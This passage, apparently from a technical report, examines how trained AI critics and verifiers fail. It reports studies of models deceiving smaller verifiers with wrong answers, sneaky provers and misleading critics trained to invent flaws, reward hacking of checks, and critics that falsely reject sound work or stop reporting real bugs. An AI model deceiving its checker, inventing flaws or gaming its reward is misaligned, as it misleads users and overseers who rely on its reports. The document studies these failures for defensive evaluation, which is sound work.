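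A test in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows why the two should be measured separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which didn't know about the deception. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was smaller, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. But every answer in the test was wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

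Developers have good reason to make verifiers more suspicious. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average rate of accepting wrong answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Training against a sneaky prover should reduce such errors, but it is unclear how many right answers the verifier would then reject.

### When rejecting everything scores well

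A verifier loses reward for rejecting a right answer. Under the logarithmic loss used by Anil and colleagues, a verifier that gives a right answer a 10% chance of being right has a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it gives a 90% chance. As with the verdict rewards described earlier, this penalty has little effect on the average loss if right answers are rare.

Correct solutions can become rare in these games. If half the solutions come from a sneaky prover that is always wrong, and the helpful prover is right 40% of the time, then 80% of all solutions are wrong, and a verifier that rejects everything is correct 80% of the time.

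Kirchner and colleagues prevent this by balancing right and wrong solutions. Their verifier also learns from comparisons, so lowering all its scores by the same amount wouldn't improve its results. Kim and Lee's verifier learns from individual solutions instead. If their solver is right 57% of the time and the sneaky solutions are all wrong, about 72% of the verifier's examples are wrong. A verifier that couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones would give every solution a 28% chance of being right and, at a 50% cut-off, reject them all. This calculation shows a risk in the design, though a verifier that can recognise right solutions would do better.

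Other experiments have produced the collapse. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to write a critique of a maths solution and end it with "True" or "False". The training data contained more wrong solutions than right ones, and reinforcement learning on it easily led the verifier to answer "False" to everything. Because this verifier has to justify its verdicts, it must exaggerate a detail or invent a flaw to reject a sound solution.

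Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by sampling right and wrong solutions equally. They then used the verifier's critiques to weight a vote among 16 solutions to each problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave the right answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a simple majority vote.

In *CoVerRL* (2026), a verifier trained without balanced sampling recognised almost none of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in variety as well as in numbers. Wrong solutions to a problem tend to vary more than right ones, so the verifier saw many more signs of error than of correctness.

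An average score can hide such a collapse. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 programs rejected every test case for their task, and these programs produced more than 93% of all false rejections. The benchmark averages each program's success rates on right and wrong cases, then rescales the result so that a program that rejects everything scores zero. These programs weren't trained in a game, but the same measure would expose a verifier that had learned to reject everything.

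Balanced training can also leave a verifier too strict for later use. Suppose half the solutions in training were right, but 90% of those it reads later are right. By Bayes' rule, a later solution that the verifier rates as 50% likely to be right is actually 90% likely to be right, provided right and wrong solutions still look the same as in training. If the developer keeps the cut-off at 50%, the verifier will reject many correct solutions that it rates below that. This is a prediction. Developers can correct for the excess strictness if they know roughly what share of the solutions are right.

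### Do subtler errors make a critic suspicious?

A verifier trained on increasingly subtle errors might start to report errors in sound answers. The best test of this comes from *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a Self-Play Critic (SPC) against a "sneaky generator" that rewrites a correct step in a maths solution to contain an error.

Another model checks each altered step by finishing the solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. The critic then writes a short critique and says whether the step is correct. It receives a reward of +1 if it catches the error and −1 if it doesn't, and the sneaky generator receives the opposite reward.

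If every step were altered, a critic that always objected would win every game. Chen and colleagues therefore mix in correct steps, and the critic loses a point for objecting to one. If half the steps are correct, a critic that objects to every step scores zero on average.

The table shows results on two sets of solutions with human-labelled steps. DeltaBench's chains of reasoning are much longer than the solutions in SPC's training data. The first row shows the model Chen and colleagues started from.

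| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| After imitation training | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round of the game | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the first round had the predicted effect. The critic caught more errors but rejected about 41% of the correct steps, up from 32%. On DeltaBench, the same critic became more lenient. After two rounds, it accepted more correct steps on both sets than before the game. Two rounds with one small model can't rule out a rise in false objections over a longer game, but they show that a rise isn't inevitable. The untrained model had by far the highest rate of false objections, so a high rate needn't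 come from adversarial training.

The second round used an earlier critic as the opponent because the sneaky generator beat the newest critic only 13.2% of the time. Training on those one-sided games against the newest critic lowered the critic's average accuracy on a third benchmark from 76.8% to 72.0%. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which trains a detector of false statements in a similar way, also found that the generator's deceptions soon became too easy for the detector to learn much from them.

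SPC can reward invented flaws in two ways. The critic earns a point for rejecting an altered step even if its reason is wrong, as it would under any reward based only on the verdict. The test of altered steps may also mislabel some of them. A correct but distracting step could mislead the other model every time, and the critic would then earn a point for calling it wrong. Chen and colleagues' results don't show how often either happens.

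A verifier might learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors. Kirchner and colleagues found that a very small model could distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but little better than chance by the last. They worry that easy clues stop the verifier from learning what makes a solution correct. A verifier that relied on style would probably reject correct solutions written in the sneaky style, though they didn't measure this.

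### Adding a player that earns reward for objecting

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the misleading role to a critic. A prover solves a maths problem, a critic comments on the solution, and the prover decides whether to revise it. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic tries to get it corrected. If it is right, a misleading critic must invent an error and earns reward only if the prover switches to a wrong answer.

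The misleading critic's whole task in this game is to invent flaws. Training reinforces an invented flaw only if it fools the prover in more than 75% of attempts, so it selects for the most convincing ones. The helpful critic isn't a reliable reviewer either. Like the misleading critic, it never has to decide whether an answer is sound, because it sees only wrong solutions. It can also earn reward, as CTRL can, for a false criticism that leads to a correct revision.

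The prover has to decide whether to keep its answer, and it loses reward if it gives up a right one. After two rounds, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter prover had risen from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 51.7% on harder problems. Nearly all of the gain came in the second round. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to stronger attacks by the trained misleading critic, but they base that explanation on sample dialogues.

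*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has a player that proposes errors and aims to cover as many real ones as possible. The paper warns that this could also produce more invented errors and minor issues. It therefore trains a separate validator, much like a meta-verifier, to decide which proposed errors are serious enough to reject the solution. When a solution is valid, the validator should dismiss every proposed error. An accurate validator protects sound solutions, but the proposer still has the same incentive to object. *RLAC* similarly divides the work between a critic and a validator.

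Games that reward a player for objecting also give that player the critic's incentive to invent flaws. SPC largely avoids this by rewarding correct verdicts on both sound and altered steps. Direct evidence is still thin, because none of these experiments compares the rate of invented flaws with and without a player rewarded for objecting.

A developer could also reward a player for exposing false rejections. No player is rewarded for finding them in Kirchner and colleagues' game, where a correct solution with a low score earns −1 in either role. If the verifier wrongly rejects an unusual but valid method, the helpful prover learns to avoid that method, and the verifier's mistake goes unnoticed.

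*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) includes a player of this kind in its analysis of a system that searches for evidence and answers questions. Its "sneaky searcher" looks for evidence that is sufficient to answer the question but so difficult that the generator wrongly declines. In the mathematical model, this player always chooses the hardest sufficient evidence. A similar player in a prover–verifier game would write correct solutions that look wrong, which should teach the verifier to accept such solutions.

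### The roles compared

In this table, a false objection is a claim that a sound answer is flawed.

| Role | What earns reward | What a false objection costs | What ties the decision to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic rewarded for each flaw | Claimed flaws that the checker accepts | The penalty for a rejected claim, which may be zero; nothing if the checker accepts it | The checker's accuracy |
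| Critic in debate | Votes against the answer | Nothing, unless it makes the judge more likely to accept the answer than a concession would | The judge's own checking and, in some versions, the generator's reply |
| Verifier | Decisions that match the known answers | Reward on that answer, but little on average if most answers are wrong | Known answers, with enough right solutions in the training data |
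| Sneaky prover | Wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly | Doesn't apply, because it makes no objections | Known answers, which confirm that its solution is wrong |

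## Detecting invented flaws and setting what they cost

Under every reward rule described so far, an invented flaw that fools the checker or judge raises the critic's reward just as a real one does. A developer has to check some of the critic's claims independently of training to find out how many are false. The developer must also decide how many false claims to tolerate, since a critic that reports only what it is sure of will miss real flaws.

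### An audit set kept out of training

An audit set is a set of answers that a developer uses only to measure the critic. Clean answers take the least work to use, because any serious flaw the critic reports in one is false. Answers with planted flaws measure recall. Neither kind is quite like the generator's ordinary output, so the set also needs unaltered answers from the generator, and people have to check the flaws claimed in those one by one.

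The reviewers shouldn't see how much reward a claim earned or which version of the critic made it, since either could influence them. They also need time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment on her own code and discovering after an hour's work that it was right. She adds that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Reviewers should therefore be able to mark a claim "undecided".

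Pairing each flawed answer with a clean copy shows whether the critic responds to the flaw or objects to everything. *RPCBench* (2026) did this with 400 requests for recommendations, each in a sound version and a version with a faulty premise. Eleven models caught the faulty premise 49.45% of the time and objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests. Without the sound requests, models that objected at random to half of everything would have scored about the same. Planted flaws also need checking. *FLAWS* (2025) had two models insert errors into 20 scientific papers, and each model produced a valid error in 19.

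Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, carried out much of such an audit on a GPT-5 system that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. They checked all 316 mistakes the system claimed to find in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. However, the checkers had built the system, and they drew the 60 papers from those in which it had reported a substantive mistake. The audit also included no papers known to be sound, which would have been useful because the system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers it read.

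### Signs of gaming

A developer can calculate these measures for every saved version of the critic:

- Flags per clean answer: the number of claimed flaws in the clean answers, divided by the number of clean answers.
- Precision per claim: the number of claims that reviewers confirmed, divided by the number they checked.
- Claims per critique: the total number of claims, divided by the number of critiques.
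- Repeated claims: the share of claims that restate an earlier one in the same critique. The developer should merge these before calculating precision.
- Share rated severe: the share of claims that the critic calls severe, compared with the reviewers' ratings of the same claims.
- Sound verdicts: the share of clean answers that the critic calls sound, and the same share for flawed answers.

In a hypothetical example with 100 answers of each type, the critic earns 1 point in training for each accepted claim and loses 0.25 for each rejected one. The checker accepts 90% of real flaws throughout, but the share of invented flaws it accepts rises from 40% to 70% as the critic learns to make them convincing.

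| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per natural answer | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Claims that the training checker accepts | 73% | 76% |
| Planted flaws found | 60% | 66% |
| Claims per critique, natural answers | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Precision per claim, natural answers | 67% | 30% |
| Repeated claims | 0% | 0% |
| Share rated severe by the critic | 20% | 55% |
| Flags per clean answer | 0.2 | 2.6 |
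| Clean answers called sound | 85% | 12% |

On the natural answers, the late checkpoint made 250 more claims than the early one, but only 20 of those were real, so a reader has to check more than twelve additional claims for each additional flaw. Most developers would still keep the late checkpoint if they looked only at the first three rows. It made no repeated claims, so checking for that sign alone would have missed the problem.

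Severity ratings need to be compared claim by claim, because the totals can be similar even when individual ratings differ. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the system called 76 substantive and the human reviewers called 86 substantive, but only 62 mistakes were in both groups. The system therefore rated 14 mistakes as more serious than the reviewers did, and 24 as less serious.

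The audit should also use the same prompt as the finished product. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of the same programs. When GPT-4o, an older model, only had to say whether the code met its requirements, it rejected 43 of 164 correct programs from the HumanEval benchmark and accepted four buggy ones. When it also had to explain and fix any problem, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones. Across all five models, 48% of the reasons for rejecting correct code were claims of faulty logic, often without a testable example, and another 14% were based on requirements that the task didn't contain. Few were complaints about style. None of these models were specially trained for the test, so the high rate of false alarms isn't evidence of reward hacking.

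### When few answers are flawed

A critic that does well on an audit set can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags in use. Suppose that 5% of answers contain a flaw, that the critic flags 80% of those, and that it also flags 10% of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

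Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or 30%, are flawed. If half the answers were flawed, as in many audit sets, the same critic would be right about 89% of the answers it flagged. In general, if $m$ is the share of flawed answers, $d$ the share of those that the critic flags, and $\alpha$ its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{md}{md + (1-m)\alpha}$$

If 5% of answers were flawed, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1% for 80% of its flags to be right. Raising recall to 100% instead would make only 34% of them right. GPT-4o's results on HumanEval imply that about 16% of its flags would be right with the short prompt and 7% with the long one, barely above the 5% expected from flagging answers at random.

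A developer should measure recall and the false alarm rate separately, then estimate from natural answers how common flaws are. Together, these figures give the share of flagged answers that are flawed. Precision per claim may be lower, because a critique of a flawed answer can still describe the wrong flaw.

### What makes a finding worth showing

OpenAI chose precision over recall for the code reviewer it trained as part of its Codex programming models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain the choice in a post with the same title as the talk. They argue that developers stop using a reviewer that produces too many false alarms, so a system that finds more bugs in principle may prevent fewer in practice. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for developers' trust. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct finding avoids, $V$ the cost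 of checking it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. By their account, the finding is worth showing when

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

Unlike the reporting threshold described earlier, this condition includes the reader's time for checking, which even a true claim takes up. It holds when $p$ exceeds

$$\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

The table applies this to made-up costs in minutes of work:

| Possible finding | Saved | Checking | False alarm | Show it if the probability exceeds |
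|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 5 | 23% |
| The same bug, easier to check | 60 | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Typo in a comment | 5 | 10 | 5 | Never |
| Leak of customers' data | 6,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.25% |

The third row shows why Trębacz and colleagues say a correct remark about style can have negative value. The second row shows that reporting less certain flaws can still be worthwhile if the critic makes them easy to check. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations from a language model cut the average time people needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three minutes. A convincing but false explanation could also save time by persuading people to stop checking.

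Precision and recall can improve together. Trębacz and colleagues found that a code-reviewing model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole codebase and run code. Instructions then adjust the balance for each project, from reporting only critical bugs the model is certain about to reporting as many findings as possible.

### Whether a code change proves the comment right

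Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for comments on human-written changes.

These figures measure usefulness better than truth. Suppose the critic reports that `mean_rating` divides by zero, and the author adds a line that returns `None` when `n` is zero. The function behaves as before, but the comment counts as a success. Trębacz and colleagues say that authors often had Codex's help with changes, and a programming agent told to deal with every comment might make this change without checking the claim.

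The same rate of code changes can result from very different levels of precision. If authors act on 60% of true comments and 10% of false ones, a rate of 52.7% implies a precision of 85%. If they act on 90% and 40%, it implies 25%. A developer would have to check a sample of comments to know which estimate is closer.

When Cursor launched its code reviewer, Bugbot, developers fixed 52% of the bugs it reported before merging their changes. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, infers that the rest were false positives. But Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions of AI comments that developers hadn't marked as resolved. In 67 the suggestion was incorrect, while in 114 the developers had accepted it but not closed the thread. Zhao's method checks the merged code, so many of those 114 would count as resolved. The 25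 suggestions that developers postponed as possible improvements would still count as false positives.

The two methods even rank the products differently:

| Reviewer | Bugs or comments addressed before merging (Zhao) | Comment threads marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

The comments come from different projects and perhaps different periods, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a crude definition can fail badly. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) describes a rule that treated a problem as fixed once the lines under the comment had changed. In small, artificial code histories, the rule was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. Cursor has a model compare each reported bug with the final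 code, which should work much better. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, says that spot checks with the developers who wrote the code confirmed nearly all of the model's decisions. But even when the model is right that a developer made the change, the code may not have needed it.

Developers' reactions also depend on a comment's style. Cynthia and colleagues found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that they acted more often on short comments containing a lot of code. A critic rewarded for code changes could earn more by proposing small, harmless edits that developers can accept with one click. Trębacz suggests using such reactions as an additional training signal, but warns against favouring what developers can measure over what would matter in the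 worst case.

### When a missed flaw is catastrophic

The last row of the cost table shows why recall matters. If missing one flaw could expose every customer's data, a reader should be willing to check hundreds of false alarms to find it.

Tuning a critic for precision also makes a clean review weaker evidence that an answer is sound. In the earlier example, 1.2% of the answers that the critic doesn't flag are flawed, compared with 5% of all answers. If a stricter critic flagged 40% of flawed answers and 1% of sound ones, two thirds of its flags would be right, but 3.1% of the unflagged answers would be flawed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. This is more dangerous when the critic doesn't report doubtful flaws.

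They make the opposite choice for the automatic checks they use when training code generators, accepting more false alarms to catch more mistakes, since no person has to read each alarm. They use separate models for the two jobs because a generator trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code.

### Searching widely, then filtering

A two-stage design is meant to achieve high recall without showing readers all the false alarms. The first stage lists every suspected flaw, and the second removes those that don't hold up. Suppose the first stage lists 100 suspected flaws, of which 20 are real, and the second keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the invented ones. The reader then sees 18 real flaws and four invented ones, so precision rises from 20% to 82%.

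Invented flaws from the search stage can still lower precision. If the search reported the same 20 real flaws among 980 inventions, the filter would let through 49 of the inventions and precision would fall to 27%. A developer who rewards the search only for recall therefore needs to limit how many claims it may make. The filter also can't recover a flaw that the search missed.

Several companies use this design. Bugbot launched with eight parallel searches, each reading the changes in a different order. It dropped any bug that only one search had found, then sent the rest to a validator. Requiring agreement removes random mistakes, but it also removes subtle bugs that only one search noticed. Cloudflare recommends a separate validator that can't report findings of its own, so it has no incentive to add flaws. Jin and Chen propose a filter that checks a reported flaw by running the original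 program and the critic's repaired version on the same tests.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search for bugs, check them and rank them by severity. The system found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the true rate of false claims could be higher because engineers may not have checked every finding they left unmarked.

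Repeating the filter removes more invented flaws, but each extra check could also discard real ones. If each check independently rejects 70% of invented flaws and 5% of real ones, the bounds in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) imply that three checks would let through under 3% of the invented flaws but could discard up to 15% of the real ones.

### Critics that stay silent

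Efforts to prevent false alarms can go too far. Kaplan writes that Bugbot became too cautious when Cursor rebuilt it as an agent that decides what to investigate. Its developers had previously used prompts to restrain it, but now had to tell it to pursue every suspicious pattern.

Reward can cause the same problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained critics on short Python programs, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. If the critic answered "correct", it earned $b$ whether or not that was true. If it answered "buggy", it earned $r$ only if it also supplied an input that exposed the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov left "correct" answers unchecked to represent bugs that a developer's tests would miss.

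On a buggy program, a critic always earns $b$ for calling the program correct, but earns $r$ for reporting the bug only if its input works. Reporting therefore earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the input works. One critic started with $p = 0.735$. If $b$ and $r$ were both 1 point, it would earn more by calling every buggy program correct. Reporting bugs earns it more on average only when $r$ is more than about 1.36 times $b$.

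Experiments on two code models, a logic task and school maths broadly followed this prediction. No run with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model giving up on the honest answer. When $pr$ was far enough below $b$, the models gave up in six of the seven set-ups. Some runs with $pr$ slightly below $b$ recovered, because practice raised $p$ before the model stopped trying.

A very high reward for finding bugs caused the opposite error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. These false reports never earned a reward, since no input can expose a bug in a correct program. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training the critic to answer "buggy" for one program also makes it more likely to give that answer for others, and the large reward for real bugs outweighed what the critic learned from correct programs. A critic can therefore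 learn to invent flaws even when the checker rejects every one, which calculating the reward for each claim separately doesn't predict. When $pr$ was twice $b$, the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training.

Clean examples also push a critic towards reporting nothing, because the right answer for them is "correct". In runs just above the threshold, the critics nearly stopped reporting bugs at first and recovered later. An audit during this dip could lead a developer to abandon a run that would have ended well. One run without correct programs had no dip, but its critic also had no examples to discourage it from calling everything buggy.

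A developer can start with a generous reward for confirmed flaws and reduce it once the critic gets better at confirming them. On the harder logic task, a model trained this way still gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time in all three runs. When training used the lower reward from the start, this share fell to between 4% and 15%, and it was no higher than 47% after 160 steps. A critic that stops reporting flaws may still be able to detect them. In a logic model that had stopped answering honestly, a simple classifier could still identify the true answer from the model's internal activity.

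*ReCrit* gives each outcome a weight: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for leaving a right one right, −0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −1 for making a right one wrong. Compared with changing nothing, a successful correction gains 1.1 points and a harmful change loses 1.6. If right and wrong answers are equally common, criticising every answer scores higher than criticising none only if it corrects wrong answers more than about 1.5 times as often as it makes right ones wrong.

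### Stated confidence and abstention

A critic that states its confidence in each claim lets readers choose their own threshold for checking claims. A bank might check every claim above 5%, while a researcher with a throwaway script might ignore anything below 50%. The scoring rules described earlier reward honest confidence, but a critic trained against an imperfect checker learns to predict whether the checker will accept a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

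An audit can correct the critic's confidence ratings. The developer collects the claims that the critic rated about 80% likely and calculates what share of them reviewers confirmed. If only 55% are real, readers should see that figure instead of 80%. The audit has to use natural answers, because a set with too many flawed answers would make the critic's claims look more reliable than they are. The developer also has to repeat the audit after further training.

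A critic can also abstain by saying it can't tell whether an answer is sound. This is more informative than silence, which a reader may take for approval. But if the reward for abstaining is too high, the critic will abstain too often. In the school maths experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a small model for saying "I don't know". When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so abstaining earned more on average once its reward exceeded about 70% of the reward for a right answer. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the trained model answered no more than a fifth of the problems, although it could have solved many of the others.

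An audit should report both the critic's precision and how often it abstains. If a critic abstains on 90 of 100 answers and makes only true claims about the other ten, its precision is 100%, but someone still has to review the 90 answers it abstained on.
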